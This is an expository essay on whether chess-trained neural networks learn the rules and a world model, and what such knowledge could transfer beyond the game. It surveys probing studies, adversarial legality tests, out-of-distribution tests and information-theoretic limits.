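# What a model that masters chess can carry over to the real world

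## Chess as a small closed world

Chess is a two-player board game with 64 squares, 32 pieces and written rules that fix how each piece moves and when the game ends. Programmers have written software to play it for about as long as there have been computers. More recently, researchers have also trained neural networks on chess to study what the networks learn. Such a network may become very good at chess, but that doesn't show how much of what it has learned applies outside chess. The game's clear boundaries make it an unusually good setting for studying that question.

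When a model trained on internet text correctly answers a question about bridges, it may have worked the answer out or seen it in the text, and nobody can list everything the text contained. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) proposes an alternative to ordinary language. Chess is a "simple, constrained, and deterministic domain" in which the researcher knows the exact position after every move. The rules fill a few pages, and anyone can check what follows from them. If a chess-trained model knows something that does not follow from the rules, that knowledge must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the people whose games it trained on or from other text in its training.

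The International Chess Federation, FIDE (2022), concedes in the preface to its Laws of Chess that they cannot cover every situation that may arise during a game. The gaps concern people and equipment, and an arbiter has to use judgement when, for example, a clock is faulty or a player touches a piece by accident. The articles on how the pieces move and which positions end the game are complete and leave no room for judgement, which makes chess a closed world.

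### The state of a game and the rule that changes it

Toshniwal and colleagues give the example of a game that begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6. Each move is written as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it reaches, and each square has a letter and a number. After these moves, each side has moved two pawns and a knight, neither has captured anything, and it is White's turn.

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what can happen next. In chess, most of the state is visible as the positions of the pieces. It also includes whose turn it is and other facts the board doesn't show, such as whether a player still has the right to castle (a joint move of king and rook). Suppose White, who still has that right, moves the king from e1 to e2 and back, while Black moves a knight from g8 to f6 and back. Every piece is where it was before, and it is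 White's turn again. But the state has changed, because under FIDE rules a player loses the right to castle once their king moves.

The right to capture *en passant* is even shorter-lived. In FIDE's sample game, Black advances a pawn two squares, from d7 to d5, landing beside a White pawn on e5. White may capture it as if it had advanced only one square, but only on the next move. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. At five occurrences or seventy-five moves, the draw is automatic. The state of the game therefore includes the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and enough history to recognise a repeated position.

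*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program built at the AI company DeepMind that takes a similar list as input. For chess, the input covers both players' pieces, the side to move, castling rights, repetitions and the count of moves without progress, along with the last eight positions. En passant has no entry of its own, but the previous position shows whether a pawn has just advanced two squares.

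A *transition rule* T takes the present state s and an action a and gives the next state, s′ = T(s, a). If White plays f1b5 in the example, T gives a state with a bishop on b5, an empty square on f1, Black to move, castling rights unchanged and a no-progress tally that has gone from zero to one. The same state and move always give the same result.

A list of moves does not show the state directly. To find where each piece stands after h7h6, one has to set up the starting position and apply T six times. A network that receives only lists of moves must either do something equivalent or rely on a substitute, such as remembering which moves tend to follow which.

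A *world model* is an internal representation of a system's states and transition rules that supports prediction or planning, though the term has other definitions. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* collects several from the AI literature and adds a more formal one from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. In that definition, a world model takes the current state and an action and computes something that can be used to predict the next state. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that researchers disagree about what a world model has to represent, how faithfully, and how to detect it.

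It may help to place models on a scale, such as one Mitchell describes that Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed, which ranks models by the questions they can help a user answer. In her solar system example, a look-up table gives memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows where the planets will be relative to each other later. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier.

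For chess, a memorised list of openings would sit at the look-up end and a diagram of one position would be a map. Something close to a simulator could also answer questions about positions that never arose, for instance where the bishop on f1 could go if White had no pawn on g2. (To g2 or h3, in addition to the squares it already had.)

### Craik's small-scale model

The idea behind the term is older than AI as a field. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed it in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), a book on how thought predicts events. He argued that if an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, it can try out alternatives and choose the best one before it acts. In the same way, an engineer can discover on paper that a bridge is too weak, without building it and sending a train across.

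Craik broke the process into three steps: translating an external process into symbols, working from those symbols to others, and translating the result back into external events. He thought both minds and machines could do this. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, was an arrangement of pulleys and levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies as the tide does, so its output closely matched the height of the water. Craik called what the machine and the tide have in common their *relation-structure*. He added that any working model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it models.

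If a network trained on game records has a model in Craik's sense, the external reality it models is a chessboard, so the word "world" can mislead here. The network's inputs and outputs are chess moves. To use it for a question about traffic, someone would have to supply a new way to translate the question into inputs and the outputs into an answer, and the network's relation-structure would also have to suit traffic.

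Craik thought that different things so often share a relation-structure because physical objects are all made of a few basic kinds of particle. This explanation does not obviously apply to chess, because people made up the rules and could have made up others.

### What "mastering chess" covers

For a model, mastering chess can mean tracking the board, telling which moves are legal, or playing well. The opening from Toshniwal and colleagues clearly separates these three achievements.

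Tracking the board means keeping a correct record of which piece is on each square after any sequence of moves. Toshniwal and colleagues test this by giving a network six moves followed by the letter N, for knight. White's knights are then on f3 and b1, so either square is a correct continuation, whether or not moving that knight would be a good move.

A legality test requires the network to combine the position with the rules of movement. The prompt is the six moves followed by f1, the square of a White bishop, and the network has to output a square the bishop can move to. The legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. An answer of g1 suggests that the network has lost track of which piece is on f1, since bishops cannot move sideways. An answer of g2 suggests that it has failed to track the White pawn there. A legality test therefore also picks up tracking failures, and a wrong answer does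 not always show whether the network failed to track the position or to apply the rules.

White has 36 legal moves in this position, and playing well means choosing a good one. The bishop can legally move to a6 or b5, but on a6 Black's b7 pawn would take it. In the recorded game, White moved it to b5. A network that also predicts b5 has matched the player's choice but has not necessarily found the best move. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that the strategic ability of such a network depends heavily on the quality of the games it trained on.

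Being able to track a game and play only legal moves does not make a player skilled. Someone who learned the rules yesterday can do both and still lose every time. A program can also play superbly without having learned which moves are legal, if its designers built the rules in. What a model must learn for itself therefore depends on what its designers gave it, which varies a good deal among systems in this field.

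One kind of system is a network trained only on move sequences. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes one that started from random weights and was trained to predict the next character in records of human games, without being given the board or the rules. A second kind is the self-play engine, which learns from games against itself. AlphaZero, for example, is given the exact rules and uses them to look ahead and rule out illegal moves, so it has to learn only which moves are promising and how a position is likely to end. The third kind is a language model trained first on a large amount of text and then on chess, such as Qwen3-8B-Chess from *ChessArena* (2025), a project in which language models play chess against one another.

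The language model's results need the most careful interpretation because it had learned many things before its chess training, quite possibly including the rules of chess. Its knowledge of the outside world is therefore no evidence about what a model learns from chess. Only comparing the model before and after chess training can isolate that training's effect.

### What might carry over

*Transfer* is the effect of learning one task on performance in another. It is *near* transfer if the tasks are alike, as when a chess player plays from a shuffled starting position, and *far* transfer if they share little on the surface, as when the same player does algebra or runs an election campaign. Transfer can also hurt performance. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, a captured piece changes sides and can return to the board, so a chess player who assumes a captured rook is gone for good may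 not prepare for its return.

Transfer can be far to different degrees and in different ways. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, describe nine dimensions that matter for transfer and blame a century of unresolved argument on the failure to specify them. On their view, it makes little sense to measure far transfer with a single number. For example, a geometry puzzle an hour after a chess lesson and a school grade a year later might both count as far from chess, but in different ways.

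Silver and colleagues applied the same algorithm to chess, shogi and Go, with almost no adjustment between games. They trained a separate network for each game from random starting weights, so the shogi network used nothing that another network had learned from chess. The work resembles transfer only because people reused the same design for each game.

A model could take three quite different things from chess. One is a fact about the world, such as that some people play better than others. This fact appears nowhere in the rules, but a model might pick it up from the games people have played.

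A model that masters chess could also learn a relational structure, which it could apply elsewhere by mapping real states and actions to game states and moves. In a fork, for example, one piece attacks two others at once and the defender has time to save only one. A fire station with one engine and two fires can be mapped to this position, with the fires as the attacked pieces and sending the engine as the defender's move. The fork then implies that one building will burn. Chess contains nothing about fires, so this conclusion depends on how well the mapping fits. If both fires are on the same street, the engine may save both buildings.

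Or the model could learn a habit from chess, such as checking each candidate before answering. A careful chess player lists a few possible moves and considers how the opponent would reply to each. Someone solving an equation can list possible solutions and substitute each one back. The procedure is the same, even though the two activities share no facts and the solver doesn't need to treat the equation as a chess position.

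Facts, relational structure and habits learned from chess each need a different test. Asking a model about the world can show whether it knows a fact, but the tester also has to show that the fact came from chess. To test for relational structure, one can describe a real situation that matches a game position and see whether the model draws the right conclusion, with or without help in finding the match. A habit should improve performance on tasks that nobody has mapped onto chess, compared with a similar learner who spent the same time on something else. A higher mathematics score after chess training would therefore be evidence mainly about habits, and would not show whether the model had learned any fact about the world from the game.

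## How much of the game a network learns from examples

A network can carry over from chess only what it has learned. If it trains on game records alone, its only task is to predict the next symbol in a list of moves. It takes in the beginning of a game and assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the symbol that did come next more probable. After millions of games the predictions are very good, but the network may have learned either the rules of chess or only something that agrees with them most of the time. Researchers have had to devise increasingly hard tests to tell which.

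### A board inside the network

A network trained to guess moves can learn to track the board because doing so reduces its errors. In the opening from the previous section, White's knight has moved from g1 to f3. The move g1f3 is one of the most common in chess, so a network that went only by frequency would still give it some probability, even though g1 is now empty. A network that tracks the knight avoids this error, and one that tracks all the pieces avoids thousands of similar errors. Training doesn't always produce such a network, though, because a shortcut that gives the right answer in nearly all recorded games reduces the error almost as much.

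If a network does track the board, the record must lie in its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Researchers can look for it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on those activations. They run games through the finished network without changing it, and store the activations x after each move with the true board. For each square, the probe then learns to compute 13 scores, one for each of the six piece types in each colour and one for an empty square. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, w·x + b, and the probe picks the label with the highest score. Because such a *linear* probe can only compute weighted sums, it would struggle to work out a position from a bare list of moves. If it gets new positions right, the network has probably already computed them.

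Probes became popular through Othello, a game in which two players place discs on 64 squares and turn over the discs they enclose. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, now known as Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves and used probes to recover the board from its activations. When they edited the activations so that the probe gave a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe works better when it labels each disc by whether it belongs to the player to move, rather than as black or white. In 2024 Karvonen did much the same for chess with his character-predicting network, and also probed for the players' skill.

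The editing step is important because researchers may be able to read the board from inside a network that doesn't use it to choose moves. In that case, editing the internal board won't change the moves.

### Two histories, one state

One can also test a network's outputs without examining its activations. The simplest such test counts how often the next move it rates most probable is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that this test can be very misleading. They imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, in which the players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the grid, makes a legal move unless that column is full. With 1,000 rows, its move is legal in more than 99% of states.

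Chess is less forgiving, since most conceivable moves are illegal in any one position. But two chess positions can have exactly the same legal moves and still be different states. If White moves the king to e2 and back after the six-move opening (e1e2 g8f6 e2e1 f6g8), White loses the right to castle but still has the same 36 legal moves, because the bishop on f1 was already blocking castling. The difference appears only after the bishop moves. The continuation f1b5 a7a6 e1g1 is legal if the king never moved and illegal if it did, so a test has to include three-move continuations to catch a network that confuses the two positions.

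Vafa and colleagues built their tests on this idea, which comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. Write L(q) for the set of all legal continuations of any length from state q, and M(s) for the set of continuations that the network accepts after the move list s. The network has recovered the rules if M(s) = L(q) for every list s that leads to q. Two requirements follow:

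- *Compression*: two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations. The lists g1f3 g8f6 b1c3 d7d5 and b1c3 g8f6 g1f3 d7d5 reach the same chess state, so a network that allows a move after one and rejects it after the other has made an error.
- *Distinction*: histories that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation, as in the castling example.

To score distinction, Vafa and colleagues take two different states and find the shortest continuations that are legal from the first but illegal from the second. *Recall* is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts from the first state and rejects from the second. *Precision* is the share of the distinctions made by the network that are real. Only precision applies to compression, because there are no true distinctions to find.

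Researchers tested networks that had learned from turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Nearly 100% of the predicted next turns were valid, and the networks usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the outputs, it had streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The route planning also broke down when they introduced detours. They report the same mismatch for Othello and logic puzzles. A weakness of the tests is that a network gives almost every move some tiny probability, so the tester has to choose a threshold below which a move counts as rejected.

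### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking for single counterexamples. They call a network *sound* if, after every legal sequence s that leaves the game unfinished, the move it outputs, m(s), is in the set of legal moves, W(s). A sound network may overlook many legal moves, as long as it never plays an illegal one. Soundness is at least attainable in theory, whereas learning the exact set of legal sequences from examples is impossible in general, even for quite simple languages.

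The study trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six collections of games and four training methods. Three collections held 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others held 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The basic training method was to predict the next symbol, and an alternative taught the network the whole list of legal options at each step. Each method was used both with and without a board probe that trained alongside the network.

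Each network then played Black, always choosing its most probable move, against an attacker, a program that played only legal moves as White. The games began from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the network's training data. For each legal White move, the strongest attacker computed the network's probabilities for Black's reply, then played the move that gave any single illegal reply the highest probability. The table shows the percentage of games in which two of the networks, both trained to predict the next symbol, broke the rules. Some values in the middle column were calculated from the reported differences between conditions.

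| How White chooses its moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make an illegal reply most probable | 97 | about 38 | 86 |
| At random | 67 | 11 | 50 |
| To make the probe's board most wrong | 54 | about 6 | 25 |
| The legal move the network expects least | 52 | about 7 | 37 |
| The legal move the network itself prefers | 17 | 29 | 35 |

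None of the 24 networks was sound. The headline comparison for the network trained on 10 million random games, 97% against 17%, needs some care because a network can also fail by announcing the end of a game that isn't over. In Balogh and Jelasity's breakdown, illegal moves alone account for 44.5% of games under the strongest attack and 6.0% when White follows the network's preferences. The parts of this breakdown don't quite add up to the totals, and for random White moves they fall far short. Still, the attack made illegal moves about seven times as frequent, and every move leading up to them was legal.

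The network trained on human games looks much sturdier in the middle column. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was simply good at staying on familiar ground, since it had learned to prefer sensible moves and those lead to sensible positions. So they opened with random legal moves, up to 30 for each player, before the attack began. The strongest attack then succeeded in 86% of games. (When White played the network's own favourites from a normal opening, most failures were false endings. About 70% of the human games stop early, usually because someone resigns, and the network may have picked that up.)

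The researchers had left out all games of more than 150 moves, and many of the networks, especially those that had learned the full list of legal options, also became suddenly unreliable beyond that point. A bishop moves the same way on move 151 as on move 150, so a network that worked from the board alone should have been unaffected. None of the 24 networks in a second set, which used a different design called LLaMA, was sound either, though some could still play legally past move 150.

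The 97% success rate shows that gaps exist and that ordinary openings lead to them, but not that the gaps are wide. A program with perfect rules except for one bug in en passant would be unsound, and an attacker who could steer towards the bug might beat it in nearly every game. The kinds of error are more informative, because they aren't confined to one obscure rule. The most common were moves by pieces that could not move at that moment, for instance because they were blocked or because moving them would leave a check unanswered, and a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and castling illegally.

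### Whether the network uses the readable board

The same 24 networks allow a test of the probes. In the network trained on 10 million random games, a probe of the last layer got 95.5% of squares right, but many squares are empty and easy to guess. On squares that held a piece, or where the probe reported one, it got 88% right. When the probe and the network were trained together, the probe got practically every square right. If the network used the board the probe reads to choose its moves, joint training should have made it much harder to trick, but the strongest attack succeeded in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without joint training.

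One of the attackers picks the White move that makes the probe's board as wrong as possible. It did produce wrong boards, but it was poor at producing illegal moves. Against the network trained on human games, it did worse than letting White play the moves the network ranked highest. Of the illegal moves it obtained from the random-game network, 86% were also illegal on the probe's board, yet the network played them. Balogh and Jelasity also compared how the activations would have to change to improve the board reading and to improve the move prediction, and found that the two directions were almost at right angles in every network. They conclude that in most of the models the extracted board has no causal role in predicting moves.

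This conclusion may be a little too strong, because their probes read the last layer. A network could use a board in its middle layers to work out which moves are legal, and by the last layer keep the board and the finished list of moves side by side. Nothing in that layer would then connect the two. The edits to Othello-GPT are more direct evidence, and they did change the predicted moves. So it seems safer to say that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee legal play, which the jointly trained networks show clearly.

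### Positions that the records do not contain

All these networks have to work out the position from the moves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, instead gave their network the position as a line of text. The network has 270 million parameters and outputs a move. It learned from about 528 million positions, each labelled with the move Stockfish chose. Before training, the researchers removed every position with a set of pieces that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions.

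The network chose a legal move in all of the ordinary test positions, and in 99.6% of puzzles and about 97% of other positions with the excluded sets of pieces. It also did so in 96.5% of starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and in 90.2% of artificial positions with up to fifteen white knights. All four illegal moves in the puzzles involved pinned pieces, which may not move because they shield their own king, but the network handled the other 338 puzzle positions with a pin correctly. Memorised positions can't explain these results, so the network must have learned something about how each piece moves that doesn't depend on which other pieces are usually on the board. However, nobody was searching for its failures in these tests.

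The network's skill carried over to other variants less well than its ability to make legal moves. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Yet on Lichess, against people and other programs, its ratings in the two games were about equal (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches the same way in both games, whereas people, like the network, can't rely on memorized openings in Chess960. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network still made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last.

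Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, searched a strong network of the same size for six strategic concepts that human players use, such as control of the centre. Recognition of these concepts fell by 10–20% on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had annotated. They take this as a sign that the network had memorised patterns. They may be right, but the board probes have shown that what can be read out of a network is not the same as what the network can do.

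Unlike Chess960, *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) keeps the normal starting position and varies whether the moves are chosen by humans or at random. Networks were trained on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move, including castling rights, en passant and the move counters. An answer counted as correct only if every detail was right. Because the training target was the true state, the study tests whether networks can learn the transition rule from human games, not whether the rule emerges from learning to predict moves. At the largest size, about 40 million parameters, four different designs scored between 99.95% and 99.99% on new human games and between 96.6% and 99.0% on random legal games of the same lengths.

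The drop from 99.95% to 96.6% raises the error rate from one position in 2,000 to one in 29, even though the rules had not changed and every move in the random games also occurred somewhere in the training data. When Walker and Lyons let the random games run to their natural length instead of shortening them, the best network scored only about 80%. One design that had come second on the shortened games, at 98.7%, fell to 61%.

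The choice of test positions can also make a network look more capable than it is. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a network of only 25 million parameters, on positions paired with their best moves. The best version found the right move in 84.6% of positions from checkmate puzzles, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT, a language model more than a hundred times as large with further training on chess texts. Tang argues that a high puzzle score is poor evidence of understanding because pattern-matching is enough to achieve it. The result shows that a specialist network with no other abilities can get such a score, but it doesn't prove that the larger models got theirs in the same way.

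In a second KinGPT result, the version trained on puzzles made legal moves 98.5% of the time in the test puzzles, while a version trained on positions from Stockfish's games against itself did so 28.3% of the time. Tang attributes the difference mainly to the kind of position in the training data. But the weaker version also learned from about 55,000 positions, compared with more than 13 million for the stronger one, and trained for a twentieth as long. With so few examples, it might have failed on any kind of position.

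### A rule that no example shows

Hiding a rule from a network is a sharper test of whether it infers rules. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained networks on games without any checks. A check is an attack on the king, which the player must answer at once by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking the line. The researchers then showed the networks the first check in each of 2,000 new games.

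Among the legal replies, the networks ranked the move the player had chosen first in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for networks with normal training. Because this comparison leaves out illegal replies, it mostly measures how well the networks recognize good moves. Another test uses pairs of positions that offer the same two moves, where only move A answers the check in one position and only move B does in the other. A ranking that ignores the board fails every pair, and random guessing would pass about a quarter. The smallest network trained without checks, at 9.7 million parameters, preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs, and the largest, at 163 million, did so in 78%. Networks with normal training reached 93–97%. These results come from single training runs, and the networks trained without checks scored somewhat lower, 57–72%, when no game appeared in more than one pair.

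So the networks had partly inferred a rule they had never seen in use. They could have inferred it from games without a check, in which kings still never step onto attacked squares and pinned pieces still stay where they are. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal stopped a network from learning from positions in which a move would expose the king. Their estimate of how much the rest of the data contributed to answering checks fell by 63%, compared with 33% or 19% when they removed random groups of positions.

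A network can prefer a legal reply to check and still be far from always playing one. Another of their networks read games that included checks but was not trained on the replies. It put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for a network trained normally.

The partial rule also consisted of separate pieces. Marosi and Antal gave the smallest no-check network 3,072 examples of replies to a check by a knight, which a player can never block. Its probability of a legal move rose from 57% to 90% in new knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal answer. Examples of blocking raised the probability in those positions to 89%. A person who had understood from the knight examples that the king must not remain under attack would have improved at both.

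### A bag of heuristics

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, gave the sceptical view of such networks its name. On this view, a network learns a great many local rules rather than a single board that it updates move by move. Each rule was useful in some common situation, for example that there is a rook on f1 after White castles kingside. Together the rules cover the training data very well. Melanie Mitchell has taken up this reading in her writing on world models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, makes a related argument from the illegal moves they play in chess.

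The networks rarely make errors in ordinary play, but even a low error rate per move can affect a sizable share of games. In the same study that found no sound network, the network trained on 10 million random games chose a legal move 99.86% of the time in 10,000 new games, and the best of the 24 reached 99.98%. Defenders of the world-model view can cite these rates and add that people who know the rules also make occasional illegal moves. But these games last 97 moves on average, so one error in about 700 moves would affect roughly one in eight games if errors were independent. When the 10-million-game network played both sides, 26% of its games ended in an illegal move or a false ending.

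The average error rate can't settle the dispute, because it could be low under either view. The views differ on where errors should occur. A general but slightly noisy model of chess would err about equally often wherever the same rules apply, whereas a collection of local rules would do well in familiar positions and worse in unfamiliar ones. Random games of matched length are therefore a better test than new human games, and the sudden failures beyond move 150 are stronger evidence than the hundreds of thousands of legal moves before it. The failure to transfer a lesson from knight checks to blocking also favours the heuristics view. So would a failure of the compression test in chess, where a network accepts a move after one sequence of moves but rejects it after another that leads to the same state.

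A bag of heuristics with one rule for each familiar situation would not produce 90% legal moves on boards with fifteen knights, or pass 78% of the paired check positions without ever having seen a check. Any local rules the networks use must therefore be fairly general. The most likely explanation is that networks of this size learn how pieces move in a form that applies well beyond their examples, but learn conditions that depend on the whole board, such as pins, checks and castling rights, much less evenly. This is a problem for transfer, because those conditions are a large part of the relational structure that someone might hope to map onto a real situation.

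Whether the parts of the rules a network has learned all draw on one internal board is a separate question, which only editing the network's activations can test directly. A researcher would change a single square in the activations, at each layer in turn, and check whether every move that depends on that square also changes. If the network uses a shared board, the bishop's path, the pin and the castling move would all change together, whereas if it uses separate heuristics, only some of them would change.

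## What the rules and the game records say about the outside world

A network that has learned the rules of chess perfectly might still have learned nothing about the world outside the game. What it can learn depends on where its information comes from. A self-play engine such as AlphaZero gets its information only from the rules, the learning program's code, and the random numbers the program uses to set the initial weights and vary the games.

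### A ceiling that training cannot raise

Information theory turns this list into a limit. Let W stand for whatever one wants to know about the world, and X for some data. The *mutual information* between them, I(X; W), is the average reduction in uncertainty about W that comes from knowing X. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If W produces X, and a procedure then turns X into a result Y without looking at W again, the *data processing inequality* holds:

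I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. An enlarged photocopy of a letter may be easier to read, but it contains nothing that wasn't in the original.

AlphaZero's training program computes the final weights θ from the rules R, the code C and random numbers S, so the weights can't contain more information about the outside world W than those three inputs contain together: I(θ; W) ≤ I(R, C, S; W). The random numbers are independent of the world, the rules and the code, so they add nothing and the limit becomes I(R, C; W). This limit is the same whether the program plays one game against itself or a hundred million.

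The rules cannot contain more information than the shortest program that implements them, and chess programs can be very short. *Toledo Nanochess* (Toledo, 2009) presents a C program that plays with "full legal chess moves" in 1,326 bytes, or 10,608 bits, about the length of a 200-word note. Part of that code searches for good moves and evaluates positions, so the rules it implements take up even less. However, Toledo doesn't mention the draw rules, which would need extra code. The chess journalist Albert Silver (2015) wrote in *The world's smallest chess engines* that a JavaScript version was one of only two programs under two kilobytes that played by all the rules.

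Machine code can be shorter still. *Toledo Atomchess Game* describes a 779-byte program (831 bytes according to its own listing) that can castle and capture en passant but promotes pawns only to queens. These lengths depend on a C compiler or a particular processor, so they are not absolute. AlphaZero's learning code adds some more bits and may reflect its designers' experience with other problems.

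Still, 10,608 bits would be enough to state several laws of physics, since Newton's law of gravity is one short equation. The rules' shortness therefore doesn't show that they contain little information about the world. That also depends on how many of those bits would have been different if the world had been different.

### Information and its consequences

The inequality seems to clash with what self-play achieves. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that AlphaZero works out tactics, openings and the relative values of pieces, and that its weights take up megabytes, although a short program can produce all of this. In their view, the apparent conflict arises because the classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could derive every consequence of the rules at once and would learn nothing from the finished engine. For anyone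 else, having the rules of chess is very different from having the results of thousands of hours of computation.

They propose a measure called *epiplexity* that takes this into account. It is the amount of structure that an observer with limited time can find in the data. To calculate it, they consider every program P that runs within a time limit and choose the one that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], which is the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, and the second term measures what still looks random to the observer.

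A *cellular automaton* shows how much the two can vary. It is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the outcome. The models soon predicted rule 15 almost perfectly but made no progress on rule 30. Chess looks much more like rule 54, on which the models improved slowly as computation increased and picked up a great deal of structure.

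In another experiment, they trained networks on Lichess games together with the final position, which adds no information because it follows from the moves. When the final position came before the moves instead of after them, the games were harder for the networks to predict, but the networks learned more structure from them, at least with enough computation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that more computation can give access to more of the information in the inputs, but never to more than they contain.

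Self-play can therefore produce a great deal of new knowledge about chess, but that knowledge applies only to systems that obey the same rules. Real chess games do, so if an engine finds that White can force checkmate in three moves, this is also true of wooden pieces in a park. An engine can even predict something about people, for instance that a strong player won't give up a queen for a pawn without a good reason. This doesn't break the inequality, because the players follow the same rules and also want to win. The prediction would fail for a player who doesn't want to win, such as a parent letting a child win.

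Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that a computer that wins at chess has won the real game, whereas one that drives well in a simulator has solved a different and probably easier problem. By 2021 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. But a simulator can't easily reproduce a police officer directing traffic, and if its designers get the officer's behavior wrong, they need observations of real streets to correct it, not more practice in the simulator. AlphaZero needs no such observations, because people invented the rules of chess and could give it the rules directly.

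### That Alien Message

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message* that people may badly underestimate how much a powerful reasoner could extract from a little data. This is a serious objection to the conclusion that the rules of chess contain almost no information about the world.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Every second, another star changes in brightness by a factor of exactly 256, and scientists read the changes as bits. They soon notice that the bits come in groups of 32 and that the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, as the rows of a picture would. The signal stops after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half. Years later, two theories survive, that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it is a cellular automaton. A second grid arrives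 after ten years, and scientists need only its first 128 bits to rule out the leading automaton theories. Further grids let physicists work out how the objects move, and humanity eventually outwits the senders.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that it reveals nothing about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated in every world the reasoner considers possible. But he argues that these limits are far above anything people achieve.

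The blogger titotal disputes the claim about the apple. One difficulty is that three frames would look the same under general relativity, Newton's theory and a bare rule that things fall with constant acceleration. Yudkowsky claims only that the reasoner would think of general relativity as a hypothesis. That is fair, but a good enough mathematician could think of it without seeing an apple. Choosing between the theories requires data for which they make different predictions. In the story, too, years of thought failed to separate the two theories, and the second grid was needed to do it.

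### Two armies, a king and a flat board

The first grid in the story is about 395 times as long as Toledo's chess program. More importantly, the grid is a projection of objects that obey alien physics, so a large share of its bits depend on that physics, while the rules of chess depend on what some people found worth playing.

A powerful reasoner could still guess a few things about the game's makers. It wouldn't know the names of the pieces, since an engine such as AlphaZero receives the king only as marks on one of its input grids. But it would know that two equal sides remove each other's pieces from a flat board, and that each side has one piece it cannot lose without losing the game. This suggests that the makers probably knew about conflict between groups, perhaps groups with a leader, and cared about a fair start. En passant looks like a repair to an earlier version of the game, because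 it removes part of the advantage of the pawn's double step.

The reasoner might also learn something about the makers of chess from how hard the game is. Adults find noughts and crosses dull because they can easily find the best moves, so the makers of chess presumably could not do the same in chess. This supports Yudkowsky because the evidence is in the rules, but nobody can use it without first working out how difficult the game is.

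How strong such clues are depends on how many other worlds could have produced the same rules. For two possible worlds W₁ and W₂ and the rules R, Bayes' theorem gives

P(W₁ | R) / P(W₂ | R) = P(W₁) / P(W₂) × P(R | W₁) / P(R | W₂)

Only the last ratio depends on chess. Suppose beings with kings are four times as likely as beings without them to invent a game like this. The rules then multiply the odds that the inventors had kings by four, which is two bits of evidence. The true factor may well be smaller, because any game needs an ending, and the loss of a particular piece is a convenient one. Even people who share the rules disagree about what the pieces represent, since the English bishop is a runner in German and a fool in French.

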